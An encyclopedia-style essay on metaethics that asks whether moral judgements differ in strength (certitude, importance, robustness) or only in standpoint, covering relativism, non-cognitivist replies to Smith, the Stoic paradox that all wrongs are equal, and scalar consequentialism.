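# Whether moral judgements can be stronger or weaker, or only differ in standpoint

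## What the question asks

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what a person does in calling an act wrong, whether such a judgement can be true, and what would make it true. The question of which acts are wrong belongs to ethics. One problem in metaethics is how to compare the judgements of people or societies that value different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the historian Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras seem to have accepted some form of relativism, roughly the view that moral truth varies with the standards of those who judge. The view gained most of its modern following from anthropology. In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association issued a statement that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values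 to be better than another's.

The same problem comes up in ordinary conversation. Maya thinks that eating meat is a serious wrong. Daniel thinks it is at most a small fault, about as bad as leaving food on the plate. A friend who says that Maya's moral judgement is stronger than Daniel's could mean any of three things.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

She may mean that Maya holds her view more firmly. Philosophers distinguish two aspects of firmness, certitude and robustness. Certitude is how confident someone is in a moral judgement, and robustness is how stable that confidence is when they get new information or reflect further. A recent convert may have a great deal of certitude but very little robustness, and abandon the view within days.

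She may instead be thinking of how serious a wrong Maya accuses meat-eaters of. Maya judges eating meat a grave wrong and Daniel judges it a trivial one, however sure either of them is. Their judgements differ in importance, which is how much value, disvalue or weight a judgement ascribes to the thing judged. Importance and certitude can vary independently. Suppose Maya thinks it only slightly more likely than not that eating meat is a terrible wrong, while Daniel is quite sure that it is a minor one. His judgement then has more certitude and hers more importance, so calling either one "stronger" is ambiguous without further explanation.

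Or the friend may mean that Maya's judgement has the better claim to be correct. Even this is ambiguous, because having good grounds for a judgement is different from being right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009), the philosopher David Lyons pointed out that people with different evidence can both have good reason for opposite judgements about the chance of rain, though at most one of the judgements is correct. Maya might likewise have thought harder than Daniel and have better reasons, yet still be mistaken.

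All of this is familiar from ordinary moral thought. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, Smith (2004) described judging an act desirable as assessing how important it is to act in that way, and added that a person can be more or less confident in the assessment and more or less justified in it. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, a commentary on Smith's argument, Lenman (2003) treated certitude, robustness and importance as separate dimensions of such judgements.

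Maya may be surer than Daniel, and she accuses meat-eaters of more than he does. We can recognise these differences without a special theory of morality, though putting their accusations on one scale is harder than it looks. But if we claim that Maya is more nearly correct, someone could reply that neither of them is more correct and that they only differ in standpoint.

An agent's standpoint is the set of values and standards from which that agent makes moral judgements. A moral code is narrower. It is the set of fundamental moral standards that a person, a group or a kind of agent accepts. Maya's standpoint, for example, includes her fondness for animals and her idea of a good life, while her moral code might consist of a few principles, such as that nobody should cause needless suffering. People who share a code can still disagree. If Daniel also accepts the principle about suffering but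 doubts that chickens suffer much, he and Maya disagree about chickens, and better information could settle the dispute. Saying that they *only* differ in standpoint is a stronger claim. It means that they could agree on the facts, reason correctly and still disagree morally without either being mistaken. Some philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Whether moral disagreements can be faultless depends on what moral judgements are.

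### Five views of "torture is wrong"

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people believe, and everybody could be wrong about that, but if it is worth $1,000, that is because people value it as they do. For a realist, "torture is wrong" resembles the fact about carbon, and would remain true even if everyone came to approve of torture. But if moral facts do not depend on what we think, we could all be mistaken about them. A realist can therefore be certain that two contradictory judgements are not both correct without knowing which to give up.

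Moral relativists hold that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a moral code. "Torture is wrong" is true relative to a code that forbids torture, false relative to a code that allows it, and neither true nor false apart from any code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, relativists in general deny that there is any vantage point outside all frameworks from which to settle matters that are relative to a framework. In morality, this means denying that there is a neutral standard for comparing codes, one that belongs to none of the codes being compared. People also use the word "relativism" for two other claims. The descriptive thesis is that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. The tolerance thesis is that when reason cannot resolve a moral disagreement, we should not interfere with people who act on judgements we reject.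 A moral realist can accept the descriptive thesis, and most philosophers deny that relativism implies tolerance.

Expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, holds that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval, or plans, and do not primarily describe facts. A. J. Ayer gave an early version in 1936, when he claimed that calling stealing money wrong is like exclaiming "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this account, "Torture is wrong" becomes "Torture!!", which names no property of wrongness. Later expressivists appeal to subtler attitudes. Those whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* calls norm-expressivists hold that the speaker expresses roughly her acceptance of norms that govern conduct and emotion. An expressivist can also say that it is *true* that torture is wrong, provided that calling a sentence true is only another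 way of asserting it.

Constructivists hold that moral or normative truth is whatever follows from the practical standpoint of agents, meaning beings who value things and have to decide what to do. So "torture is wrong" can be true, but agents do not discover this the way they discover what diamonds are made of. Constructivists disagree about how much follows from the practical standpoint. Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Kant, argues that to be coherent, anyone who values anything must value the capacity for rational choice in herself and in others. On her view, torture is therefore wrong for every rational agent. Sharon Street, who builds on Hume, argues that what follows depends on the values a particular agent starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) relates her example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who values suffering above all.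 On Street's view, he would have reasons to torture people for fun, and his reasoning would contain no mistake.

Error theorists agree with realists that someone who says "torture is wrong" is trying to state a fact. But error theorists think the attempt always fails, because nothing has the property of being morally wrong. Atheists commonly take a similar view of "God loves you". They think the sentence makes a real assertion, but there is no God to make it true. An error theorist may detest torture and campaign against it while denying that it has the moral property that the word "wrong" is supposed to name.

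The five positions overlap. Street's constructivism makes normative truth relative to an agent's practical point of view, and she does not find this alarming. A relativist can also be a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism describes someone who believes that different castes have different duties because the universe is objectively that way. For this person, moral truth is relative to a group but does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Absolutism, the opposite of relativism, holds that moral claims are true or false without reference to any individual or group, and an absolutist need not be a realist. Expressivists are harder to classify. Some critics, including Philippa Foot, have argued that expressivists must accept a form of relativism, but Simon Blackburn, himself an expressivist, has argued that his view avoids it.

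### Whose standards count

If truth is relative to a moral code, we still have to ask whose code. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes' version of Lyons's example, Claudia has an abortion. Alice judges that Claudia acted wrongly, and Barbara judges that she did not.

An agent relativist judges an act by the norms of the agent's own group. Claudia acted rightly if her act accords with her group's norms, whatever the norms of Alice's and Barbara's groups. If Claudia's group permits abortion, then Barbara is right and Alice is wrong, even if everyone Alice has ever known agrees with her. Agent relativism therefore allows for many moral errors, mostly by outsiders.

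An appraiser relativist looks to the standards of the person judging. Alice's and Barbara's judgements are each valid if they accord with the norms of the judge's own group, so both may be valid even if they seem to contradict each other. Lyons thought the charge of incoherence applies mainly to this version, since two sets of standards apply to the same act. He added that agent relativism is also open to the charge, because Claudia may belong to two groups whose norms conflict, such as a church and a profession, and both sets of norms then apply to her act. Appraiser relativism is the more common position, though Gilbert Harman's version of relativism combines elements of both, since it depends on agreements that the judge and the person judged have both entered into.

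Agent relativism is the thesis that two people can be subject to different moral demands without a shared demand that explains the difference. This is a stronger claim than that what people ought to do depends on their situation. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, illustrates the difference with drivers, who ought to keep left in England and right in France. Both drivers are subject to one principle, that people should drive on the side which law and custom prescribe. That principle, together with their different situations, explains why they ought to do different things, so people who aren't relativists can accept this case too.

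### Degrees and standpoints

Two further questions are easily confused. One is whether wrongness is graded, and the other is whether the truth of a moral judgement is relative to a standpoint. A feature is graded if things can have it to a greater or lesser degree, as people have height. Being a prime number is not graded, since no number is more prime than another. Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other, so there are four possible views. People who say that morality is "not black and white" often seem to mean both that wrongness is graded and that moral truth is relative to a standpoint.

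| | Truth is not relative to a standpoint | Truth is relative to a standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongness is graded** | Torture is a worse wrong than breaking a promise, whoever is judging. | By one code torture is worse than blasphemy; by another, blasphemy is worse than torture. |
| **Wrongness is not graded** | All wrongs are equally wrong, as the Stoics claimed, and this holds for every rational being. | Eating pork is wrong by one code and permissible by another, and in neither code is any wrong worse than another. |

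The rows concern wrongness itself, not anyone's confidence in a moral judgement, which can vary in all four cells. A Stoic could be more certain that theft is wrong than that lying is, while insisting that neither is worse than the other. Error theorists fit none of the four cells, because they hold that no judgement that an act is wrong is true, even relatively. They can still ask, as an anthropologist might, whether people who live by a given code treat some wrongs as worse than others.

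One predicate can be both graded and relative, as the top right-hand cell requires, because degrees don't need a single fixed scale. Harman's comparison with tallness helps to show this. To call George tall is to say that he is tall in relation to some class of people. He may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Tallness is also a matter of degree.

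Whether George is tall depends on the comparison class, but whether he is taller than Paul does not. The order from shorter to taller stays the same, and only the point at which "tall" begins changes. In the example of torture and blasphemy, however, the two codes rank the acts in opposite orders. A relativist who thought morality was relative only in the way tallness is would have to grant that every code ranks acts in the same order and that codes disagree only about where wrongness starts.

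## How strongly a moral judgement is held

Nora has promised a friend that she will try his lamb stew. She is 99% confident that breaking a trivial promise like this one is slightly wrong, and 30% confident that eating meat is gravely wrong. Her judgement about promises has more certitude, but her view about meat has more importance. That view may be too weak to call a judgement, since she thinks eating meat probably isn't gravely wrong. But she takes the possibility seriously enough to hesitate over the stew.

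Robustness can vary independently of both. If Nora picked up her view of promises from her parents and never examined it, one afternoon with a persuasive friend might lower her confidence from 99% to 60%. Her 30% confidence about meat may have stayed the same through years of reading about animal minds. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects have moral rights, though she has seen little evidence. As she sees more evidence, her confidence may stay just as low but become harder to change.

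Michael Smith set out the three dimensions in a paper first published in 2002. He defined robustness as the stability of confidence alone, but importance can also change over time. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, gives the example of someone who reads about the successes of non-violent protest and comes to think political activism is more important than before, while also becoming more confident in that judgement.

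Certitude and importance both affect how strongly it is rational to be moved by a judgement. Great confidence about something minor should sometimes outweigh faint confidence about something major, and sometimes be outweighed by it. Nora's promise gives her a reason to eat the stew, and her doubts about meat give her a reason not to. How she ought to choose is a separate problem, but a theory of moral judgement should at least explain why she feels pulled both ways.

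### Smith's argument against non-cognitivism

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are desires, or attitudes like desires, and not beliefs. Smith argued that this cannot be right, because desires have too little structure. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Lars Bergström had already raised the problem in a Swedish textbook in 1990. The argument has two premises:

1. Moral judgements vary in three ways: in certitude, in importance and in robustness.
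2. Desires and similar attitudes vary in only two relevant ways: in strength and in stability over time.
3. Therefore, moral judgements are not desires or similar attitudes.

Suppose Nora's judgements are simply two aversions, one to breaking trivial promises and one to eating meat. If the strength of an aversion is how sure she is, her aversion to breaking promises is much stronger, and nothing about the two aversions reflects her thought that eating meat would be the graver wrong. If strength is importance, her aversion to eating meat is stronger, and nothing reflects her doubt that eating meat is wrong at all. Stability cannot supply what is missing, because it corresponds to robustness, and people can be very sure of opinions that they will drop next week. Non-cognitivists who treat moral judgements as plans, such as Allan Gibbard, seem to be in an even worse position, because it is doubtful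 that plans come in degrees.

Cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements are beliefs, can more easily explain what it is to hold a moral judgement more or less strongly. They include realists, error theorists, and relativists who think that a moral judgement is a belief about what some code requires. A belief has a content, which is what the person believes, and a degree, which is how confident she is of it. Nora believes to degree 0.99 that breaking a trivial promise is slightly wrong, and to degree 0.3 that eating meat is gravely wrong. The words "slightly" and "gravely" are part of what she believes, and the numbers measure how confident she is of it. Robustness is then how little her confidence would change if she learned or reflected more.

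A non-cognitivist could reject the first premise and deny that anyone is ever more or less certain of a moral judgement. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, thinks A. J. Ayer would have been happy to do so. But MacAskill and colleagues find the denial incredible, and today's leading non-cognitivists agree that moral uncertainty is real, so these non-cognitivists have tried to account for all three dimensions in their theory.

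### Adding a belief

Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, pointed out that Smith's argument depends on the unstated assumption that non-cognitivists may appeal only to features of desires. They can instead say that a moral judgement combines a desire with a belief about some non-moral matter, and that its certitude comes from the belief.

Lenman explains certitude and importance in terms of an improved self. When he wonders whether abortion is wrong, he wonders what attitude he would take to it if he knew all the facts and were very clever. Certitude is his confidence that his improved self would have a certain desire, and importance is how strong he thinks that desire would be. He is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to marry by now. Ridge writes of an ideal advisor instead,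 and stresses that people disagree about what makes an advisor ideal. Some may insist that the advisor be altruistic, and others that he care about the word of God. Both accounts remain non-cognitivist because the choice of whose advice to follow expresses a desire.

Nora's case fits these accounts well. She is 99% confident that her advisor would mildly disapprove of her breaking the promise, and 30% confident that her advisor would strongly disapprove of her eating meat.

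But even if Nora found out exactly what a fully informed and very clever version of herself would think about meat, she could still wonder whether that person was right. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Lenman's account captures only her empirical uncertainty about what a certain kind of person would approve of. They say it leaves out fundamental moral uncertainty, which would remain even if she knew all such facts.

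In 2003 Ridge answered a similar objection by saying that the difficulty affects only a narrow range of cases. Ordinary people understand the question of how confident they are that pleasure is good for its own sake, but he doubted that they would understand being asked how confident they are in their concept of goodness as what God would command. He seems to have dismissed this second question too quickly, since many people would recognise the doubt of a believer who begins to wonder whether God's commands really settle what is right. Lenman suggested that being confident in an advisor means being confident that the advisor would himself endorse one's following his advice. But a fanatic's ideal advisor would probably also endorse the fanatic's following his advice, and the fanatic could be sure of this while starting to doubt his whole outlook.

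Ridge later revised his account to deal with fundamental uncertainty. In the new version, Nora's certitude depends on how confident she is that the advisor would approve, and on how strongly she desires to do what the advisor would approve of, relative to her other desires. If she lost some of her respect for the advisor, she would become less certain of her moral judgements even if she knew exactly what the advisor thought. Ridge chose relative strength because depression can weaken all of a person's desires at once without making her doubt morality.

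Bykvist and Olson objected in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009) that, on this view, falling in love would make people less certain of their moral judgements. MacAskill and colleagues suggest measuring a desire's relative strength by dividing its strength by an average of the strengths of the person's other desires. If Nora's desire to follow her advisor has strength 6 and her other desires average 3, the ratio is 2. Falling in love raises the average to 4, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. On this view, she is now less sure that breaking promises is wrong, though nothing has happened to her moral views. Using absolute strength would avoid this result, but then a bout of depression would make her doubt all her moral judgements.

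Another problem is that confidence and desire have different scales. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete certainty. Desire has a minimum, complete indifference, but no obvious maximum. Without a maximum, it is hard to say what complete moral certainty would be, or how someone could be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. Ridge came to find these objections powerful, so he looked for a different account.

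### Adding a second attitude

Other non-cognitivists have tried to do without the belief and add a second desire-like attitude. Smith had considered one such proposal, that to value something is to desire to desire it. Certitude might then be the strength of the higher desire, and importance the strength of the lower one. Smith thought this assignment arbitrary, since it could just as well be reversed. MacAskill and colleagues add an example in which a demon will harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises, whether or not you actually keep them. You would very strongly desire to desire to keep your promises, but you would be no surer than before that you have a moral reason to keep them.

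Andrew Sepielli's proposal is more promising. He uses an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On his view, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame is. Nora is strongly for mildly blaming people who break trivial promises, and weakly for severely blaming people who eat meat. Certitude and importance can therefore vary independently, as they should.

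Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, also made a more general argument from the Frege–Geach problem, which non-cognitivists already face. The problem is to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences. Someone can accept that *if* lying is wrong, then paying others to lie is wrong, without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" cannot express disapproval of lying in that sentence. According to Sepielli, any form of non-cognitivism with even a chance of solving this problem can also answer Smith. Forms with no chance of solving it are implausible anyway, so Smith's argument would not make things worse for non-cognitivists.

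In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson rejected the proposal that a person's certainty in a moral judgement is how strongly they are for praise or blame, and Bykvist made the case again with MacAskill and Ord. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, may be certain that murder is wrong yet be against blaming murderers because he thinks blame does no good. A listless person may become less strongly for praising charity work without becoming less confident that it is right. Replacing blame with another attitude would not help, because some practical consideration, such as a demon's threats or rewards, could always give people reasons for or against having that attitude.

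Sepielli had an answer to the problem about the scale. The probability that it will either rain or not rain is 1, and nothing can be more probable. He suggested that, by analogy, everyone is to degree 1 for *either blaming or not blaming* an act, and that this fixes the maximum. But Nora is slightly less than fully for blaming people who break promises, so she would have to prefer "either blaming them or not blaming them" to blaming them. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such a preference could ever guide what anyone does.

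### Mixed feelings

Makins rejects the second premise of Smith's argument. He thinks even a simple desire-like attitude has a third dimension, because people can be more or less ambivalent.

Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, so someone who was torn could get the same score as someone who didn't care. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately. This made it possible to describe someone like Leontius in Plato's *Republic*, who badly wants to look at some corpses and is also disgusted by them. According to Makins, people are ambivalent when they have motivating reasons for two mutually exclusive options, and more ambivalent when those reasons are stronger and more evenly balanced. Makins takes moral doubt to be ambivalence of this kind.

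Makins's best example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student could not decide during the Second World War whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. The student was torn, not merely uncertain as one might be about tomorrow's weather. Makins also cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use, which found that ambivalent attitudes predict behaviour less well than unambivalent ones. We would expect this if ambivalence were low certitude, because people are usually less motivated by judgements they doubt.

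Ambivalence seems to explain one familiar kind of moral doubt but miss another, which makes Nora a harder case for Makins. Suppose she has no great love of animals and no taste for lamb. She might have hardly any conflicting feelings about meat and still be unsure whether eating it is wrong. Conversely, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients may feel strong reasons on both sides and yet be certain which of them should have it. Makins sets aside the example of someone who is 40% confident in one moral theory and 60% confident in another, because he thinks hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers reflects in this way. He is probably right that few people put numbers on their moral doubts, but they can wonder whether they are mistaken about meat without using numbers or feeling torn.

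John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder compared some moral uncertainty to hesitation over borderline cases of a vague word such as "bald". Ridge replied that people agonise over whether to tell someone that his wife is unfaithful, but nobody agonises over whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2017) argued that the comparison faces the same problem with fundamental certitude as the earlier accounts, and that Eriksson and Francén Olinder's alternative proposal has unacceptable implications.

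### Betting on a moral judgement

*Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) describes all the attempts by Lenman, Sepielli and others as failures. Ridge came to think that these attempts, including his own earlier proposals, wrongly accepted that certitude must be a part or feature of the moral judgement itself. He suggested instead that expressivists should say about moral confidence what everyone else says about confidence in general.

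On a common view, how confident people are of something depends, roughly, on what they would risk on its being true. The risk can be something other than money, as when someone who crosses the road at a red light bets her life that the drivers will stop. Suppose that Nora cares equally about every dollar and is offered a ticket that pays $100 if eating meat is gravely wrong. If she would pay up to $30 for it, her confidence is 30%. She would pay up to $99 for a similar ticket on her judgement about promises. Her price depends on how likely she thinks the ticket is to pay, not on how grave the wrong would be, so it measures certitude and not importance. Robustness is how little her prices would change as she learned more.

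It is hard to imagine how anyone could collect the winnings from a bet on a fundamental moral claim. James Dreier had remarked that neither realists nor expressivists can really explain what it would be to win such a bet, but Ridge thought that both could do better. Someone who believes that she will be punished in the afterlife if lying is wrong makes a bet whenever she lies. An atheist may simply want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and she risks failing whenever she acts on a moral judgement.

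Ridge used the same desire to explain how certitude affects what people do. His character Jones has to choose between a life of pleasure and the life of a struggling artist. Jones thinks the artist's life is very slightly better, but he is 99% confident that pleasure is good at all and only 55% confident that achievement is. If he has a reasonably strong desire to do what is best, he will choose pleasure, because choosing the artist's life carries a much greater risk of failing to do what is best.

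Ridge admitted that betting is an imperfect measure of confidence. The offer of a bet can change a person's confidence. I may be almost sure that I won't bang my head against the wall in the next minute, but less sure if somebody offers me money to do it. How much I would bet on one claim also depends on my confidence in others, such as that the bookmaker will pay. Ridge argued that these problems arise for realists too, since they also need an account of confidence.

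Expressivists face further difficulties of their own. To make sense of the bets, they have to explain thoughts such as "if eating meat is gravely wrong and I eat this stew, I will be punished", which raises the Frege–Geach problem again. Their theories also seem to describe settled judgements, and Nora has not settled what to think about meat. Ridge concluded that expressivism may be in trouble if believing something is just having a degree of confidence in it. He thought expressivism was safe if settled beliefs and degrees of confidence both exist and neither reduces to the other.

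Smith's argument therefore gives non-cognitivists something more to explain, but does not refute their view. Whether they can explain it depends largely on whether they can solve the Frege–Geach problem. Cognitivists have less to explain, because they can treat a moral belief like any other belief.

### What conviction settles

None of these accounts implies that Nora is more likely to be right when she is more certain. Her 99% confidence is a fact about her. Suppose her brother is 99% confident that there is nothing wrong with breaking a trivial promise. A realist will say that at least one of them is mistaken, and an appraiser relativist may say that neither is. But the realist and the relativist can agree on how confident Nora and her brother are, and on how easily each would change their mind. Surveys suggest that people tend to treat their most firmly held moral beliefs as objective,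 but this is also a fact about the people who hold them.

In some fields confidence is good evidence. If it rains on 90% of the days when a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, we should take her forecast for tomorrow seriously. We can check her record because we can see whether it rained. To test Nora and her brother in the same way, we would need to know which of their past moral judgements were correct. A relativist could check those judgements against a code, but would learn only who is more reliable by that code. A realist would need a list of moral truths, and people who disagree about morality will probably disagree about what belongs on it.

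## Whether acts can be more or less wrong

Nora calls one wrong slight and another grave, so she assumes that some wrongs are greater than others. Most people assume this too, but the Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, did not. In 46 BC Cicero, who was not a Stoic, wrote *Paradoxa Stoicorum*, a short defence of six Stoic claims that most Romans found absurd. The third claim is that all wrongs are equal and all right acts are equal.

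### The Stoic argument

The argument starts from the idea that virtue does not come in degrees. Virtue is complete agreement with reason. Nobody can agree with reason more than completely, and anyone who agrees with it less than completely does not have virtue yet. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act rightly is to act in complete agreement with reason.
2. An act either agrees completely with reason or does not.
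3. So all wrong acts are alike in failing to agree completely with reason.
4. So all wrong acts are equally wrong.

Cicero compares doing wrong to crossing a line. Anyone who crosses it has committed the offence, however far past it he goes. The Stand-Up Philosophers' *Stoic Paradoxes* quotes Cicero as measuring crimes by people's bad intentions, not by how things turn out.

The best-known comparison comes from a later work of Cicero's, *De Finibus*, in a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Drowning and a Puppy's First Sight* (2019). A man drowning just below the surface is as unable to breathe as one at the bottom, and a puppy about to open its eyes sees no more than a newborn. Likewise, someone who has made some progress towards virtue is just as miserable as someone who has made none. The passage is about misery rather than wrongs, but the reasoning is the same.

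Neither of the drowning men can breathe, but one is nearer the surface and it would take less to save him. To conclude that they are equally badly off, a Stoic has to assume that misery is all or nothing, like being unable to breathe, rather than a matter of degree, like depth. His opponents deny exactly this. Cicero also pointed out in *De Finibus* that, on the Stoic view, Plato, who never attained perfect wisdom, would have been as blind as Phalaris, a tyrant notorious for roasting people alive in a bronze bull. Committed Stoics were willing to accept this, so it would not have changed their minds.

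Cicero's reply about lyres is more damaging. The Stoics had said that if several lyres are out of tune, they are all equally out of tune. Cicero answered that this is ambiguous. "Out of tune" is equally true of each lyre, but one may be further out of tune than another. The step from 3 to 4 contains the same mistake. Murder and breaking a promise to have lunch both fail to agree with reason, but it doesn't follow that they fail by the same amount.

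The Stoics also argued that a pilot who wrecks his ship steers equally badly whether it carries straw or gold, and so a man does equal wrong whether he beats his father or unjustly beats a slave. Cicero replied that the cargo has nothing to do with the art of steering, but the person one beats has a great deal to do with duty. Even when he was defending the Stoics in *Paradoxa Stoicorum*, he said that killing a slave unjustly is one wrong, while killing one's father is many, because the son attacks the man who fathered him, fed him and taught him, and so deserves a greater punishment. But if one act can contain more wrongs than another, the Stoics have accepted that some acts are more wrong than others.

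Another Stoic argument is that all wrongs are equal because they all come from weakness and inconsistency, which are equally great in everyone who is not wise. Cicero denied that they are equally great, and added that wrongs vary with the importance of what they concern. The second reply seems right even if the first is not, since two people with the same fault of character might commit very different wrongs, such as stealing an apple and killing someone.

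A weaker version of the paradox is easier to defend. In *Transgressions Are Equal, and Right Actions Are Equal*, Rönnedal (2016) used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to prove that if stealing an apple and killing your partner are both wrong, then *not* stealing the apple is as good as *not* killing your partner. Rönnedal judges each by the best situations in which it is true. In the best situations where you don't steal the apple, you also don't kill your partner, and vice versa, so the two are equally good. But this compares ways of avoiding wrong, not the wrongs themselves. The best situation in which you steal an apple may be far better than the best one in which you kill someone, and Rönnedal acknowledges that the system cannot prove that two wrongs are equally bad.

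### What makes one wrong more serious

One can agree with the Stoics that wrongness is all or nothing and still think murder worse than theft. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, concedes that no act is more wrong than another, but holds that some are more *seriously* wrong. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall, which a person either is or isn't, and seriousness to how far over six feet the person is. Someone who is six foot one and someone who is six foot ten are both over six feet, but the second is over by much more.

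Hurka suggests several tests of how seriously wrong an act is. You should feel more guilt about a more serious wrong and, other things being equal, you deserve more blame for it. These tests need care because motives also affect blame. Killing from sadistic hatred is more blameworthy than killing from anger at an injustice, even if the killings are equally serious wrongs.

The seriousness of a wrong also seems to matter when we choose under uncertainty. In an example of Frank Jackson's, a doctor can give a patient one of three treatments. One of the first two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The third would certainly cure him almost completely. If she knew all the facts, the third treatment would be the wrong one to give, since one of the others is better. To minimise only her chance of acting wrongly, she would therefore have to gamble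 on one of the first two. Peter Graham proposed that she should minimise the expected seriousness of any wrong she does, which favours the third treatment. Someone who thought all wrongs equal could not give her this advice.

Hurka describes two ways to measure how seriously wrong an act is. Both start from W. D. Ross's theory, on which we have many duties of different strengths, such as keeping promises and saving lives, and must weigh them when they conflict. On the absolute strength view, only the strength of the violated duty counts, while on the gap view we subtract the strength of the duty that the act fulfils. Suppose that one act violates a duty of strength ten and fulfils a duty of strength six, while another violates a duty of strength six and fulfils a duty of strength one. The first act is more seriously wrong on the absolute strength view, by ten to six, but the second is more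 seriously wrong on the gap view, by five to four.

The gap view seems right when the duty is to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six because he wants to catch a TV show, has done less wrong than if he had saved nobody. The gap view seems less plausible when the duty forbids harming people. A doctor who kills a homeless man and uses his organs to save five patients has fulfilled a weighty duty to save lives, but Hurka doubts that she should feel much less guilt for the killing. Yet it would be strange if the lives she saved made no difference. He therefore suggests counting both the duty's strength and the gap for wrongs of this kind.

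Suppose that killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty. The duty not to kill is then as strong as the duty to save twenty, and we can measure each killing by the number of lives it would be equally wrong not to save. If the two considerations count equally, we get:

| The doctor kills one person and saves | Strength of duty alone | Gap alone | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
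| nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| two people | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| five people | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| nineteen people | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least a certain number of others. Derek Parfit thought that killing one person to save one fewer than that number is only slightly wrong, which fits the third column. On Hurka's mixed view, this killing is still seriously wrong. Hurka admits that he has no decisive argument against someone who prefers the gap view throughout, and his case depends on intuitions about guilt that not everyone will share.

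Some modern theories cannot easily account for some acts being more wrong than others. Under one version of Kant's test, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory. A world is either self-contradictory or not, so falsely promising to have lunch would seem to be as wrong as murder. Hurka counts this against the theory, as most people would.

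The Stoics' claim that all right acts are equal is closer to the truth than their claim that all wrong acts are. If you have only one permissible option, nothing else you could do is right to a lesser degree. But Hurka thinks that right acts from different choices can differ in importance. Jean Chrétien, the former Canadian prime minister, has often expressed pride in keeping Canada out of the Iraq War. If he was right, he has more reason to be proud of that than of a correct decision about a minor appointment.

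### Better and worse without right and wrong

Norcross goes further and removes the line between right and wrong from the foundations of ethics. He is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by how good their consequences are. His book *Morality by degrees* (Norcross, 2020) defends a view he calls scalar consequentialism, on which acts are only better or worse than the alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts. On this view, morality gives us stronger and weaker reasons but does not demand anything.

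Norcross's (2006) main argument, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, concerns giving to charity. Suppose that people ought to give at least 10 percent of their income. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11 and 12 percent. If the line at 10 percent matters in itself, it is more important to persuade Smith to give the higher amount. But Norcross points out that the extra $5,000 does as much good whoever gives it, so a consequentialist should try equally hard to persuade each of them. He also thinks that any line would be arbitrary, even one that required us to do the most good we can. In a race, we treat first place as very different from second, but we also give medals to the top three, and we could have drawn the line somewhere else.

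The argument is not meant for people who think that keeping a promise matters apart from its consequences. On their view, keeping a promise can differ in an important way from breaking it, however similar the results.

Even for consequentialists, the argument seems to show less than Norcross wants. He assumes that crossing a line between right and wrong must make an extra difference, but on Hurka's gap view it need not. If you ought to save twenty people, saving nineteen falls short by one life, and the step from nineteen to twenty is no bigger than the step from two to three. So a consequentialist can say that giving 9 percent is wrong and still try equally hard to persuade Smith and Jones. Lawlor (2009) similarly argues that right and wrong can be derived without difficulty from something that comes in degrees, and that Norcross has shown only that consequentialists don't *care* about permissibility.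 Norcross could answer that there is no point in drawing a line that nobody has reason to care about.

The most common objection is that a scalar theory leaves out obligation. Suppose a doctor hears of an epidemic in a remote village, where she could help at great risk to her life. Norcross can tell her that going would be best, but not whether she has to go. A person who asks what she must do already knows that some of her options are better than others, so Norcross can seem to have ignored her question. The objection also applies to murder. Norcross can say that murdering someone is vastly worse than leaving him alone, but not that morality forbids it at the most fundamental level.

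Norcross replies that the objection confuses guiding people with giving them orders. If I judge that cauliflower is better for me than pizza, I have a reason to choose it without anyone commanding me to, and the bigger I think the difference is, the stronger the reason. Moral reasons can work the same way, and someone who wants to do the best she can will feel guilty when she does much less. He also allows that we might go on talking about right and wrong in everyday life, and even punishing people on that basis, if doing so has good results. In the book he adds an account on which a sentence such as "that was right" can be true, depending on the context of the speaker.

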